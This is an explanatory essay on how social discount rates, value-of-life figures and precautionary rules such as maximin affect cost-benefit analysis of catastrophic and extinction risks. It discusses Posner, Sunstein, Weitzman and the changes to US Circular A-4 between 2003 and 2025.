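# Discounting future generations in cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic and existential risks

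## How discounting shrinks a distant catastrophe

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's expected benefits and costs in money. Analysts convert future benefits and costs into today's money with a social discount rate, the percentage by which a government reduces their value for each year of delay. The rate has a modest effect on the analysis of a rule that pays off within a few years, but it can determine on its own whether benefits exceed costs when the benefits arrive in a century. *Climate Change and Future Generations* (Revesz and Shahabian, 2011) gives the example of a 2010 US federal rule on car emissions, for which estimates of the harm done by a metric ton of carbon dioxide ran from $5 to $65. The discount rate alone accounted for the spread between $5 and $35, while the $65 figure assumed greater damage from the emissions.

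The problem is most severe for catastrophic risks, which threaten harm on the scale of tens of millions of deaths or more, and for existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Much of the expected harm from these disasters may occur far in the future, where discounting has the most effect.

Analysts usually put a monetary value on deaths by using the value of a statistical life. Sunstein and Rowell (2007) explain the calculation in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits*. If workers want $600 on average to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, then 10,000 of them together want $6 million to accept a risk that will probably kill one of them, so the value of a statistical life is $6 million. Sunstein and Rowell point out that the name is misleading, because the figure is what people will pay or accept for a small change in risk, scaled up, rather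 than the price of a life. Analysts also multiply the size of a possible loss by its probability to get the expected loss.

### The formula and an example

A disaster that killed 125 million people would cost $1 quadrillion (a thousand trillion dollars), counting only the deaths and valuing each life at $8 million, as Sunstein and Rowell often do. If the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected loss is $100 billion.

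What that is worth today depends on when it falls. Money invested at a yearly rate r grows by a factor of (1 + r) every year, so the sum that would grow into a given loss by year t is

present value = loss / (1 + r)^t

The table applies the formula to the $100 billion, at three rates that US guidance has used at one time or another.

| Years until the disaster | At 7 percent | At 3 percent | At 2 percent |
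|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $51 billion | $74 billion | $82 billion |
| 100 | $115 million | $5.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| 200 | $133,000 | $271 million | $1.9 billion |

The choice of discount rate changes the present value of a disaster ten years away by less than a factor of two, but at 200 years it changes it by a factor of more than 14,000. At a rate of 7 percent, a government should pay no more than $133,000 to eliminate the more distant risk.

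A catastrophe's present value is proportional to its probability but shrinks exponentially with delay. If scientists learn that the chance is one in 1,000 rather than one in 10,000, every figure in the table rises tenfold. Each added delay of about ten years halves the present value at a 7 percent discount rate, as does one of 23 years at 3 percent or 35 years at 2 percent. A long delay can therefore outweigh a very large difference in probability. At 7 percent, a quadrillion-dollar disaster that is certain to happen in 200 years has a present value of $1.3 billion, less than 3 percent of the present value of a one-in-10,000 chance of the same disaster in ten years.

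Sunstein and Rowell rightly argue that uncertainty about the far future, including the chance that our descendants may find a defence, affects how likely the harm is. It belongs in the one in 10,000 probability, so it does not justify shrinking the harm further through the discount rate r. An analyst who lowers the probability because our descendants may find a defence, and then raises r for the same reason, has counted the same doubt twice.

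Both defenders and critics of discounting accept this arithmetic. Samida and Weisbach, who defend discounting, concede that it is easy to construct cases in which saving one life today means letting most of the world perish later. The two sides disagree about whether the reasons for discounting apply to such cases.

### Which reasons survive extinction

The simplest reason to discount future benefits is that money can earn a return. A dollar the government spends on a precaution could have been invested instead, so the precaution costs the return on that investment. Another reason is that our descendants will probably be richer than we are, and an extra dollar benefits a rich person less than a poor one. Some people also care less about wellbeing that comes later, which economists call pure time preference.

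Two of these reasons meet in the Ramsey formula, after the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014), in *Declining Discount Rates*, derive it by imagining a planner who compares a little money today with one dollar in year t. The planner is indifferent when the two produce the same extra wellbeing, after marking down future wellbeing at a rate δ for coming later. With a standard assumption about how the value of money falls as people consume more, the answer is

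discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and η measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. In 2003 the British government put δ at 1.5 percent, η at 1 and growth at 2 percent, which gives a starting rate of 3.5 percent. An analyst can instead take a rate from the financial markets. The two methods would agree in an idealised economy, but they often differ in practice.

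Now suppose that the disaster in the example is human extinction, still priced at $1 quadrillion for the moment. The growth reason for discounting no longer applies, because it assumes that people in year 200 will be richer and need the dollar less, and after an extinction there are no such people. The victims' wealth before the disaster would raise the value of the loss, because they lose their lives, and people pay more for safety as they grow richer. The Ramsey formula also fails, because it applies to small changes along a path that consumption will follow anyway. Extinction would end that path. As consumption falls towards zero, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit, and the formula yields no usable rate.

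The investment reason for discounting fails in part. At 3 percent, $271 million put into a fund today becomes $100 billion in 200 years, enough in principle to compensate the people then alive for bearing the risk. But in the one case in 10,000 where the disaster happens, nobody is left to collect the money. The generation that bears the risk may find that acceptable, just as a worker accepts higher pay for a dangerous job. But the fund does nothing for the people who would have lived afterwards, who never agreed to the risk.

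The investment argument for discounting is partly right. If a defence against the disaster will still be available in a century, money invested now at 3 percent will buy 19 times as much of it then, assuming its price stays the same. Waiting is then sensible and doesn't treat future people as less important. But this applies only to precautions that can be delayed. Revesz and Shahabian object that arguments from investment returns generally leave out irreversible harm and the rising cost of repairing damage. With extinction, the whole problem is that the harm is irreversible.

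The only remaining reason to discount is pure time preference, which doesn't depend on what happens to anyone. It also has the weakest moral support. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" in 1928 and attributed it to a weak imagination. If δ is the only term left and its value is zero, the expected loss stays at $100 billion whatever the date. At the British rate of 1.5 percent, which includes an allowance for disasters that would wipe out a policy's returns, the expected loss falls to $5.1 billion at 200 years. Both figures are far above the $271 million in the table.

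### Why an uncertain rate falls over time

Nobody knows what discount rate will be right for the next two centuries. The economist Martin Weitzman proved in 2001 that if the correct rate is constant but unknown, averaging over the possibilities is equivalent to using a single rate that declines as the horizon lengthens. This is because one should average the discount factors, the fractions by which each rate multiplies a future sum, not the rates themselves.

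Suppose that discount rates of 1 percent and 5 percent are equally likely. If the disaster is 100 years away, the $100 billion is worth $37 billion at 1 percent and $760 million at 5 percent. The average is $18.9 billion, which is equivalent to discounting at a single rate of about 1.7 percent. At 200 years, the two values are $13.7 billion and $5.8 million, the average is $6.8 billion, and the equivalent single rate is 1.35 percent. The rate falls because the 5 percent case contributes less and less to the average, and at 200 years it contributes almost nothing. An analyst who used the midpoint of 3 percent would get $271 million at 200 years, about a twenty-fifth as much.

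The effective discount rate declines over time only if uncertainty about the rate persists. If the rate were drawn afresh every year, high years and low years would tend to cancel and the effective rate would stay flat. Cropper and colleagues report that in two centuries of US interest rates, shocks do carry over from one year to the next. Uncertainty about economic growth can also make the effective rate decline, through the Ramsey formula. In one of their illustrations, growth averages either 1 or 3 percent with equal probability, δ is zero and η is 2, and the rate falls from 3.8 percent today to 2 percent after 300 years. Britain and France had adopted declining discount rates by 2005.

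Cropper and colleagues warn that some methods produce discount rate schedules that barely differ from a flat rate, while others produce rates that fall a long way. At very long horizons, the effective rate approaches the lowest one the analyst thought possible, so the debate becomes about what that lowest rate should be. If the analyst gives a rate of zero a 10 percent chance, the expected present value of the $100 billion never falls below $10 billion.

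### Money, lives and people not yet born

A declining discount rate shrinks distant losses less, but it doesn't answer the moral objection that a death in 200 years is as bad as a death today. Sunstein and Rowell reply that agencies discount money rather than deaths, because they value a reduction in risk by what people will pay for it. If people in 20 years will pay $80 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, everyone agrees that their $80 is worth less than $80 today. In their view, a person who objects to the outcome should object to valuing safety by willingness to pay rather than to discounting.

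The argument for discounting money seems correct for people now alive. In the ten-year row of the table, most of those at risk are also the people who would pay for the precaution, and they can invest whatever they don't spend. At longer horizons, the same argument, applied in full, removes most of the shrinkage that made discounting look alarming. Sunstein and Rowell say that an analyst must first raise the future valuation to reflect growing incomes, and only then discount it. If incomes grow at 2 percent and willingness to pay keeps pace, the 200-year loss is 52 times larger before discounting begins. Discounted at 3 percent, its present value is then $14.2 billion rather than $271 million.

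They do not claim that the method is fair to later generations. In one of their examples, a town called Presentville gains $6 million from pollution that will kill 100 of its residents a century later. At $8 million a life, the deaths count for $800 million before discounting, but discounting at 7 percent makes the pollution look worthwhile. They put each discounted life at $581, which is the figure for 10 percent. At 7 percent it is about $9,200, or $920,000 for all 100 deaths, so the pollution still passes. At 3 percent, which agencies have routinely used alongside 7 percent, the deaths count for about $42 million and the pollution fails.

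Sunstein and Rowell find two faults with defending the discounted result as the bargain that the two generations would make if they could meet. In that bargain, the living would invest their gains and hand over the proceeds. The first fault is that nothing would hold the living to the deal. The second is that nobody can say what bargaining position each side would start from, since the living could threaten their successors with never existing. When the risk is extinction, whether those successors will exist is the matter in dispute. Sunstein and Rowell prefer to compare long-delayed harm to a tort, a wrong for which one person can sue another. They give the example of a bomb that people plant today to explode in two centuries, where the delay does not excuse the bomber.

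Even so, they think that refusing to discount is the wrong remedy because it can leave future generations worse off. Suppose that an agency discounts costs at 3 percent but does not discount the $100 billion. A $5 billion precaution easily passes the cost-benefit test. But delaying it for a year lowers its cost to $4.85 billion in today's money and still prevents the same disaster. The agency will face the same comparison next year, so it never acts. Viscusi makes the same point about saving lives in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*: $100 million that would save 33 people now will save 34 if the government invests it for a year at 3 percent. The paradox is real, but it has less force when the disaster has a known date, because the agency can gain by waiting only until year 199 at the latest, and only if the precaution still works by then.

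Sunstein and Rowell would keep the discount rate and settle what the living owe future generations in a separate inquiry. This is sensible but incomplete. For climate change, they propose cutting emissions and creating a fund to help the people most at risk, but a fund cannot compensate anyone for extinction, so only prevention remains. They also offer no way to weigh a duty to prevent extinction against the $271 million figure that the analysis has already produced. Kysar (2007), in *Discounting . . . on Stilts*, doubts that officials would keep the two inquiries separate. Cost-benefit analysis appears to include every relevant consideration, so officials facing a hard moral problem will be tempted to let the calculation settle it.

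Viscusi would count effects on future generations in full and discount them at the same rate as effects on the living. He regards this as already generous, since a selfish generation could set their value at zero. He also shows that a lower rate for later generations produces odd results. Suppose the present generation lasts 50 years, and its losses are discounted at 3 percent while those of its successors are discounted at 1 percent. The $100 billion loss is then worth $22.8 billion if the disaster strikes in year 50 and $60.2 billion if it strikes in year 51. That jump is indefensible, but it comes from switching rates at a boundary. Weitzman's averaging has no boundary, and under it a later loss never counts for more than an equal earlier one. Viscusi's objection therefore defeats the case for a special lower rate for future generations, but not the argument from uncertainty.

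A more basic objection to both Viscusi's argument and the use of market rates is that one person's trade-offs over time are not trade-offs between people. Someone who saves for retirement gives up money now to have more later themselves. Revesz and Shahabian argue that nothing can be inferred from such choices about how much the living may take from the unborn. Kysar adds that even an analyst who wants to respect impatience should discount only over the years when the affected people are alive. For a victim aged 40 in year 200, that means 40 years of discounting instead of 200, which at 3 percent gives an expected loss of about $31 billion. Kysar also objects to treating the extra investment as compensation, because some members of the generation meant to gain from it would die as a result.

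Surveys of the public do not settle the rate either, because the answers depend on how the question is worded. Sunstein and Rowell describe a 1993 survey in which people were indifferent between saving one life now and 45 lives in a century, which implies a rate of about 3.9 percent and would cut the $100 billion to $2.2 billion. In another study, most people judged a single death from pollution next year and one in 100 years to be equally bad, which would leave the full $100 billion, 45 times as much.

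Eric Posner took the most extreme position in the 2007 University of Chicago symposium, arguing that agencies should ignore distant generations. In their introduction, quoted in Crespi (2011), David Weisbach and Sunstein said they believed that every essay in the symposium held that future generations should count, so Posner's position is best read as a claim about agencies and not about morality. It may be defensible as a division of labour in which elected politicians decide what is owed to future generations. But in the example it shrinks the loss more than any discount rate would, because an agency that followed it would value the disaster 200 years away at zero, apart from whatever people alive today would pay out of concern for their descendants.

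## Pricing extinction and acting on small probabilities: Posner and Sunstein

Eric Posner would have agencies ignore distant generations, but his father, Richard Posner, wanted governments to do more to prevent human extinction. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who helped found the economic analysis of law, wrote *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). The book applies cost-benefit analysis to asteroid impacts, particle-accelerator accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism, and concludes that all four deserve more attention than they get. He explained the neglect largely in psychological terms. According to *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), Resources for the Future's summary of a talk he gave that year, he blamed an "imagination cost", meaning that most people find such hazards too weird to take seriously.

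### The price of extinction

Posner priced extinction at $600 trillion. He doubled the number of people then alive, 6 billion, to allow for future people who would never live, and valued each of the 12 billion lives at $50,000. As Stone explains in *Anti-Prognostication* (2005), the studies Posner cited put the value of a statistical life at about $7 million. Posner used a much lower figure because the studies come from rich countries, where people pay more for safety, and because they cover risks far larger than the chance of extinction. He thought the value of a life changes with the size of the risk. A worker who wants $7,000 to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of death would want far more than $1.2 million to play Russian roulette, although the risk is only 167 times larger. If people demand more per unit of risk when the risk is large, he reasoned, they may demand less when it is tiny.

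In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) rejects this step, which cuts the value of a life about a hundredfold once the risk falls below one in a million. The Russian roulette effect fades at risks of around 1 in 1,000, and standard models of choice give a constant value of life below that. The lack of studies of smaller risks does not prove that the value drops, because at $5 million a life a one-in-a-million risk is worth only $5, which a study could hardly detect. People do ignore many small risks, but they overestimate the ones they dread or cannot control.

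Parson is right, and Posner's own figures show the problem with cutting the value of a life to $50,000 for extinction. For a smaller, more likely asteroid strike that would kill 1.5 billion people, Posner valued each life at $2 million, which puts the cost at $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for the death of everyone. He meant the $50,000 as a deliberately low estimate, but that doesn't excuse ranking the smaller disaster as the worse one.

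Posner's best-known use of the $600 trillion figure is his analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, which began running in 2000. Some physicists had asked whether its collisions might create a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that would convert all the matter it touched and crush the Earth into a ball about 100 metres across. Posner guessed that the collider's research was worth $250 million a year for ten years, or $2.1 billion at a 3 percent discount rate. Construction cost $600 million and operation $130 million a year, for a total of $1.7 billion at the same rate. This left a net benefit of $400 million before counting the risk.

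Posner used an annual risk of 1 in 10 million. Multiplying this by $600 trillion gives an expected loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years when discounted at 3 percent. This turns the net benefit of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million.

This is only a reason not to have built the collider, though Stone takes it as a reason to close it. By 2004 the $600 million construction cost was sunk. On Posner's figures, each further year would bring $250 million in benefits and cost $190 million, including the risk, so keeping the collider open passes the cost-benefit test.

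The table changes one assumption at a time in Posner's estimate of the extinction risk.

| Assumption | Range | Present value of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 7 percent to zero | $420 million to $600 million |
| Value of a life | $50,000 to $5 million | $510 million to $51 billion |
| Yearly probability | 1 in 500 billion to 1 in 50,000 | $10,000 to $102 billion |

The top of the range for the value of a life is based on Parson, who estimates that a conventional figure would raise the cost 40 to 100 times, depending on how it reflects differences in wealth between countries. The probabilities are upper limits that Brookhaven's risk assessors calculated under different assumptions. The discount rate has little effect because the danger falls within ten years. Removing discounting improves the collider's result to exactly break-even because the benefits come after the construction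 cost.

### Where Posner hid the future

The discount rate also affects Posner's calculation through his doubling of the population. He knew how much depended on the rate. Stone reports his example, borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit, that at 5 percent one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Posner thought that market rates trivialise the welfare of future generations, but that counting every future life equally until the sun destroys the Earth would leave the living with a bare minimum. He conceded that it is unclear how much people should care about their remote descendants, and called the doubling a crude adjustment. Parson complains that Posner sketches several alternatives to ordinary discounting but never uses them.

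If the population stays at 6 billion and people live for 75 years, 80 million are born each year, and the doubling amounts to a discount rate of about 1.3 percent. At 3 percent, all future people would count as 2.7 billion lives instead of 6 billion, and at 7 percent as 1.1 billion. Even at 7 percent, extinction would cost about 60 percent of Posner's estimate. Changing the value of a life from $50,000 to $5 million affects the estimate far more.

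That comparison holds only while the discount rate stays well above zero. The physicist Adrian Kent, whom Posner cites, estimated that 100 quadrillion people could live before the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Counting them all equally would multiply Posner's price by about eight million. So the value of a life matters far more than the choice between discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, but much less than the choice of whether to discount future lives at all.

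### Reading a probability off a budget

Often nobody knows the probability of a disaster well enough to calculate an expected loss. Posner's answer was to run the calculation backwards, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis:

implied probability = yearly spending / loss if the disaster happens

If the probability implied by a government's spending is much lower than the best available estimate, the government is probably spending too little. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on tracking asteroids. Dividing that by the $3 quadrillion loss from the smaller asteroid gives an implied yearly probability of about 1 in 800 million. A British task force had estimated 1 in 250,000, about 3,000 times higher. At that probability, the expected loss is $12 billion a year.

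According to Reason magazine's report on one of his talks, Posner put the cost of a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, and government spending to prevent one at $2 billion a year. Those figures imply an annual probability of 1 in 500,000, which Posner thought much too low. Parson agrees and guesses that the true figure is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

The asteroid and bioterrorism calculations do not discount the disaster, because they compare one year's spending with one year's risk. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, explains the principle with a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century on average. That averages 2,500 deaths a year, which officials should compare with the yearly cost of protection. The method suits hazards that could strike at any time, but not a disaster that cannot happen for another century.

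Climate change is different because Posner assumed that a catastrophe would permanently cut output by 20 percent. For the United States, that meant losing about $2 trillion a year forever, a loss with a present value of $67 trillion at a 3 percent discount rate, $29 trillion at 7 percent, and $200 trillion at 1 percent. Parson corrects Posner's spending figure, delays the catastrophe by a few decades, and gets an implied probability of about 1 in 10,000 a year. This is close enough to experts' estimates that existing spending might have been about right. Because the gap is so small, a different discount rate could change the conclusion.

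Parson also objects that the method compares total spending with total risk, when what matters is how much protection the next dollar buys. If a 1 percent increase in spending cuts the probability by k percent, the best budget satisfies

spending / loss = k × probability

Posner's formula assumes that k is 1. If no precaution works, k is zero and the government should spend nothing, however terrible the threat. The objection makes little difference for asteroids, because existing spending would be right only if k were about 1/3,000. Doubling the budget would then cut the risk by only 0.02 percent, which seems far too pessimistic. The objection could reverse the result for climate change, where Parson estimates that spending is too low by a factor of ten or less.

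Martin and Pindyck (2014), in *Averting Catastrophes*, raise a problem with assessing each disaster separately, as Posner does. Every possible catastrophe is a background risk that affects how much people should pay to avoid the others. Governments should therefore consider all sources of risk at once, as the American Economic Association puts it in a summary of their work.

Some of these choices are also easier to express in money than others. Parson thinks cost-benefit analysis works for asteroids and broadly for climate change, where the question is how to buy safety cheaply. But preventing bioterrorism may mean restricting research and civil liberties, and Posner stops using his own framework when he discusses those restrictions.

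### Why precaution can forbid everything

Many European governments prefer the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for action against grave threats even when nobody knows how likely they are. Posner found it too vague. Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, makes the more serious objection that the principle forbids the measures it requires, because precautions carry risks too. Banning the insecticide DDT protects birds but removes what may be the best defence against malaria in poor countries. Banning asbestos leads manufacturers to use substitutes with dangers of their own. The expense of regulation may also kill people, because poorer people die younger. One estimate is that every $15 million of regulatory cost leads to one death. An official who took the principle literally could neither regulate nor refrain from regulating. Sunstein thinks the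 principle seems to give guidance only because its users consider one of the risks and overlook the others.

This argument is convincing for ordinary hazards but weaker for extinction. Sunstein himself notes that when a risk threatens the whole human race, taking precautions is unlikely to carry an equally serious risk. Closing a collider would mean giving up knowledge, and perhaps medical technology, but it wouldn't endanger humanity.

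Sunstein therefore defends a narrower rule, which he calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. It applies under Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. In those conditions, he thinks officials may do best to follow maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He expanded his account of catastrophic risk in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he still holds that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is disastrous enough.

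The difficulty is deciding how much to spend on precautions. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting John Rawls, would allow maximin only if people care little about what they give up by following it. Sunstein replies that this makes the rule trivial, since everyone favours eliminating a catastrophic risk at almost no cost. He would accept significant costs within four limits: precautions must not create catastrophic risks of their own, they should be the cheapest that work, they should not fall hardest on the poor, and their cost must still be taken into account.

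The fourth limit brings back the problem that maximin was meant to avoid, which is having to judge how likely the catastrophe is. Sunstein would have every nation pay $2 million to remove an uncertain danger of climate catastrophe. But if removing it cost half the world's standard of living, he would first want evidence that the catastrophe has a "not-so-low" probability. If officials must know whether the probability is high enough, they are no longer acting under Knightian uncertainty.

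Maximin also leaves the discount rate in place. Suppose that a $2 billion precaution would prevent the quadrillion-dollar disaster 200 years away. At 7 percent, that disaster has a present value of only $1.3 billion, even if it is certain. An official comparing present values would do nothing, because the worst result of doing nothing is a $1.3 billion loss and acting costs $2 billion. Maximin protects the far future only if officials rank the outcomes before discounting them.

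### Can officials do without probabilities?

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, an essay that also proposes changes to federal guidance, argues that officials cannot avoid using probabilities. People who say that nobody can put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow still take the train, which they wouldn't do if they thought an attack likely. Decision theorists make a related point with a "Dutch book", a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone whose probabilities are inconsistent. The usual response is that a sensible person can refuse to bet. Phillips-Robins answers that a government cannot, because doing nothing is also a choice, and society bears the loss if that choice is wrong.

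This proves less than Phillips-Robins suggests. A decision does imply something about probabilities, which is why Posner could infer one from the asteroid budget. But nobody had arrived at his figure of 1 in 800 million by deliberately estimating the risk. Sunstein had already objected that probabilities inferred from people's choices aren't credible unless theory or repeated experience supports them. Phillips-Robins replies that bad estimates should be improved, since intuitions about precaution suffer from the same biases. This is good advice, but it doesn't tell an official what to do while the estimates remain bad.

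The practical objection to maximin is stronger. Phillips-Robins imagines a new heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of harming millions of people. Maximin would rule out the drug, which can't be right. In a pandemic, maximin doesn't distinguish between the options, because every policy leaves some chance of the worst case. An official might be able to rank policies by how likely they make the worst case without precise numbers. But deciding how much to spend on each policy requires at least a rough idea of how much it lowers the risk. Setting a minimum probability below which maximin doesn't apply also requires numbers, and an official who has them can use them in a cost-benefit analysis.

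### When the expected loss has no limit

Cost-benefit analysis has difficulty with extreme outcomes. Human heights roughly follow a bell curve, clustering around an average, and nobody is nine feet tall. Changes in stock prices have fat tails, meaning that extreme changes are much more likely than under a bell curve. Phillips-Robins notes that the largest monthly rise in the US stock market between 1871 and 2021 was about 50 percent, whereas the expected maximum under a bell curve was about 16 percent. Climate warming may also have a fat tail. If there is a 5 percent chance that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide warms the Earth by more than five degrees, warming of more than six degrees is very unlikely under a bell curve, but with a fat tail the chance of more than ten degrees could exceed 1 percent.

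Weitzman, who proved the result about uncertain discount rates, also showed that a fat enough tail can make the expected loss infinite. He called this the dismal theorem. As a simplified example, suppose that η in the Ramsey formula is 2, so the loss of wellbeing roughly doubles each time consumption halves. If each further halving is half as likely as the one before, each adds about the same amount to the expected loss. Consumption can keep halving without end, so the total grows without limit. If each halving were only a third as likely as the one before, the total would be finite.

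No positive discount rate solves this problem, because an infinite loss divided by any finite number is still infinite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk.

The obvious reply is that extinction limits the loss, because nothing can be worse than losing everything. People accept small risks of death in exchange for other things, which they wouldn't do if they regarded death as infinitely bad. In *How Much Should We Pay to Avoid the Tiny Risk of Total Destruction*, Bailey reports that the economist William Nordhaus similarly objects that Weitzman assumes societies would pay unlimited sums to avoid catastrophe.

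The reply is correct, but the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the limit. In the example, stopping after 20 halvings instead of 10 doubles the expected loss, even though the first 10 already cut consumption by 99.9 percent. Once the loss is finite, the discount rate and the price of extinction matter again. The theorem is best read as a warning that the result may depend on outcomes that analysts know almost nothing about.

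### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Even a finite loss can dominate a decision if it is large enough. Phillips-Robins compares a programme that will almost certainly save a few thousand lives from air pollution with research that has a minute chance of preventing human extinction. If extinction is bad enough, the comparison favours the research at almost any probability above zero. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In an extreme version, known as Pascal's mugging, someone can stop any project just by suggesting that it might end the world. Discounting does little to prevent this when the supposed danger is immediate, as with the collider.

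Fanaticism is hard to reject outright. Saving a million lives with a probability of 0.99999 is better than saving one life for certain, and a slightly lower probability of saving vastly more people seems better still. If each step multiplies the probability by 0.99999, the probability is about 1 in 22,000 after a million steps and keeps falling towards zero. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must therefore say which step was a mistake.

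Phillips-Robins thinks the problem is less serious in practice, because officials should compare a surprising estimate with what they already know about similar policies. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim that it will save billions suggests an error in the analysis. In some models, the probability that a claim is true falls so quickly as the claimed benefit rises that larger claims have a lower expected value. This is a better way to express doubt than Posner's valuation of each life at $50,000, because it lowers the estimated probability of the disaster without lowering the value placed on the victims' lives.

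The response works against claims supported by little except the size of the stakes. It doesn't justify ignoring asteroids, because astronomers can estimate the danger from tracked objects and past impacts. For cases that depend on a very low probability of an enormous loss, Phillips-Robins would also require officials to make a plausible argument in words. For the collider, that argument would be that cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon throughout its existence without turning it into strange matter.

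## What US guidance required, and the reforms proposed

Phillips-Robins wants to amend Circular A-4, in which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to analyse their rules. Before issuing a major rule, an agency prepares a regulatory impact analysis, a study of the rule's costs and benefits. OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) then reviews the analysis. OMB issued the circular in 2003, rewrote it in 2023 and restored the old text in 2025.

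### How the rates changed

OMB's first guidelines recommended a discount rate of 10 percent, which it cut to 7 percent in 1992, as Cordes (2026) recounts in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. In 2003 OMB told agencies to report results at both 3 and 7 percent. A joint comment from the Institute for Policy Integrity explains that the 3 percent rate was an estimate of how much less society values consumption when it comes later, while the 7 percent rate was an estimate of the return on capital. If a rule had important effects on later generations, an agency could add a calculation at a lower but positive rate.

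The table shows the present value of a $100 billion expected loss in 200 years under each version of the guidance. The 2023 figures would be higher if they used the lower rates that OMB proposed for distant years.

| Version | Main rate | Present value of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 text | 7 percent | $133,000 |
| 2003 text | 3 percent | $271 million |
| April 2023 draft | 1.7 percent | $3.4 billion |
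| November 2023 final text | 2 percent | $1.9 billion |

Both of the 2023 rates come from the same bond yields. OMB took the average yield on ten-year Treasury notes from 1993 to 2022, subtracted inflation as measured by the consumer price index, and got 1.7 percent. It then switched to the price index for personal consumption expenditures because, according to Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025) in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB said this index better reflects how people buy substitutes when prices change. Inflation is about 0.3 percentage points lower by this index, so the rate rose to 2 percent. This technical correction reduces the value of the loss in the table by more than 40 percent.

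Neither rate is based on a view about what the living owe to future generations. In a legal summary of the final text, Bergeson and Hutton describe OMB's method as almost identical to its 2003 method, with newer numbers. OMB also planned to update the rate every three years, so the weight that agencies gave to people in the 2220s would have changed with the bond market. The draft had offered the Ramsey formula as an alternative, which would have let an agency argue that pure time preference should be zero, but OMB removed it from the final text. The formula would not always have produced a lower rate; Cordes points out that it gives 3.5 percent under the British assumptions.

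For distant catastrophes, dropping the 7 percent rate matters far more than moving from 3 to 2 percent. OMB had used 7 percent because money firms spend complying with a rule might otherwise have been invested productively. As Pizer and Prest explain in their article *Circular A-4* (2025), the 2023 circular accounted for lost investment through the "shadow price of capital". An analyst converts each dollar of lost investment into the consumption it would have produced, then discounts everything at the consumption rate.

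Suppose a $500 million precaution would prevent the loss in the table but displace investments that would have paid 7 percent a year forever. Each displaced dollar would have paid 7 cents a year, which is worth $3.50 at a 2 percent discount rate, so the precaution costs $1.75 billion. It still passes, because the loss it prevents is worth $1.9 billion at the same rate. If the loss is discounted at 7 percent instead, it is worth $133,000, and the precaution fails because its $500 million cost is nearly 4,000 times the benefit. The results differ so much because a 7 percent rate shrinks the benefit every year, whereas the shadow price raises the cost only once.

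### What agencies had to count

A discount rate affects only the harms an analysis includes. If the analysis stops after 50 years, a disaster in year 200 is left out whatever the discount rate. In the final 2023 text, OMB told agencies to look far enough into the future to capture every cost and benefit that could affect the decision. In *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) also welcomed a footnote on catastrophic risk in the draft. They said it encouraged analysts to consider whether a rule involving such a risk might impose costs on future generations.

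OMB also changed how agencies should treat risk. In 2003 it presumed risk neutrality, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion counted the same as a certain loss of $1 million. In 2023 it assumed that people dislike risk, and set η from the Ramsey formula at 1.4. With that value, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 90 percent of all consumption is as bad as a certain loss of 0.38 percent, about four times the expected loss. If the disaster would destroy 99 percent of consumption, the equivalent certain loss is about 13 times the expected loss. As the possible loss approaches 100 percent, the equivalent certain loss does too. Applied to extinction, the method therefore implies that society should give up almost everything to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of it, much as Weitzman's dismal theorem does.

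The change in geographical scope may have mattered more than either of these. The 2003 text told agencies to focus on costs and benefits to US citizens and residents, while the draft also included effects on people abroad (GW Regulatory Studies Center 2023). Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so an agency that counts only their deaths cuts the estimated cost of human extinction about 25-fold. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 percent raises the present value of a loss 200 years away only sevenfold. Agencies following the 2003 text still report foreign effects, but separately from the main total.

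### Was 2 percent too low?

Cordes, who reviewed the draft for OMB, thought 1.7 percent was falsely precise and probably too low. The 30 years of bond yields used to calculate it include a long period when the Federal Reserve held interest rates down. Cordes preferred a default of 3 percent, with 2 percent as a low case and 4 or 5 percent as a high one. Viscusi, in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, shared the concern about the Federal Reserve and wanted agencies to keep reporting results at 3 percent as well. Viscusi also warned that an agency needs strong economic evidence for its discount rate, especially if it uses a different rate for the long term, and cannot defend its choice simply by citing OMB.

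Pizer and Prest defend the revision by arguing that market interest rates have fallen since 2003 and that research on discounting has advanced. They are not neutral observers, since they had joined Morgenstern, Newell and colleagues (2023) in supporting the draft in *RFF Comments on the Proposed Revisions to Circular A-4*, and OMB based its example of the shadow price on a paper they wrote with Richard Newell. But they acknowledge that lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 percent can by itself more than double the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide.

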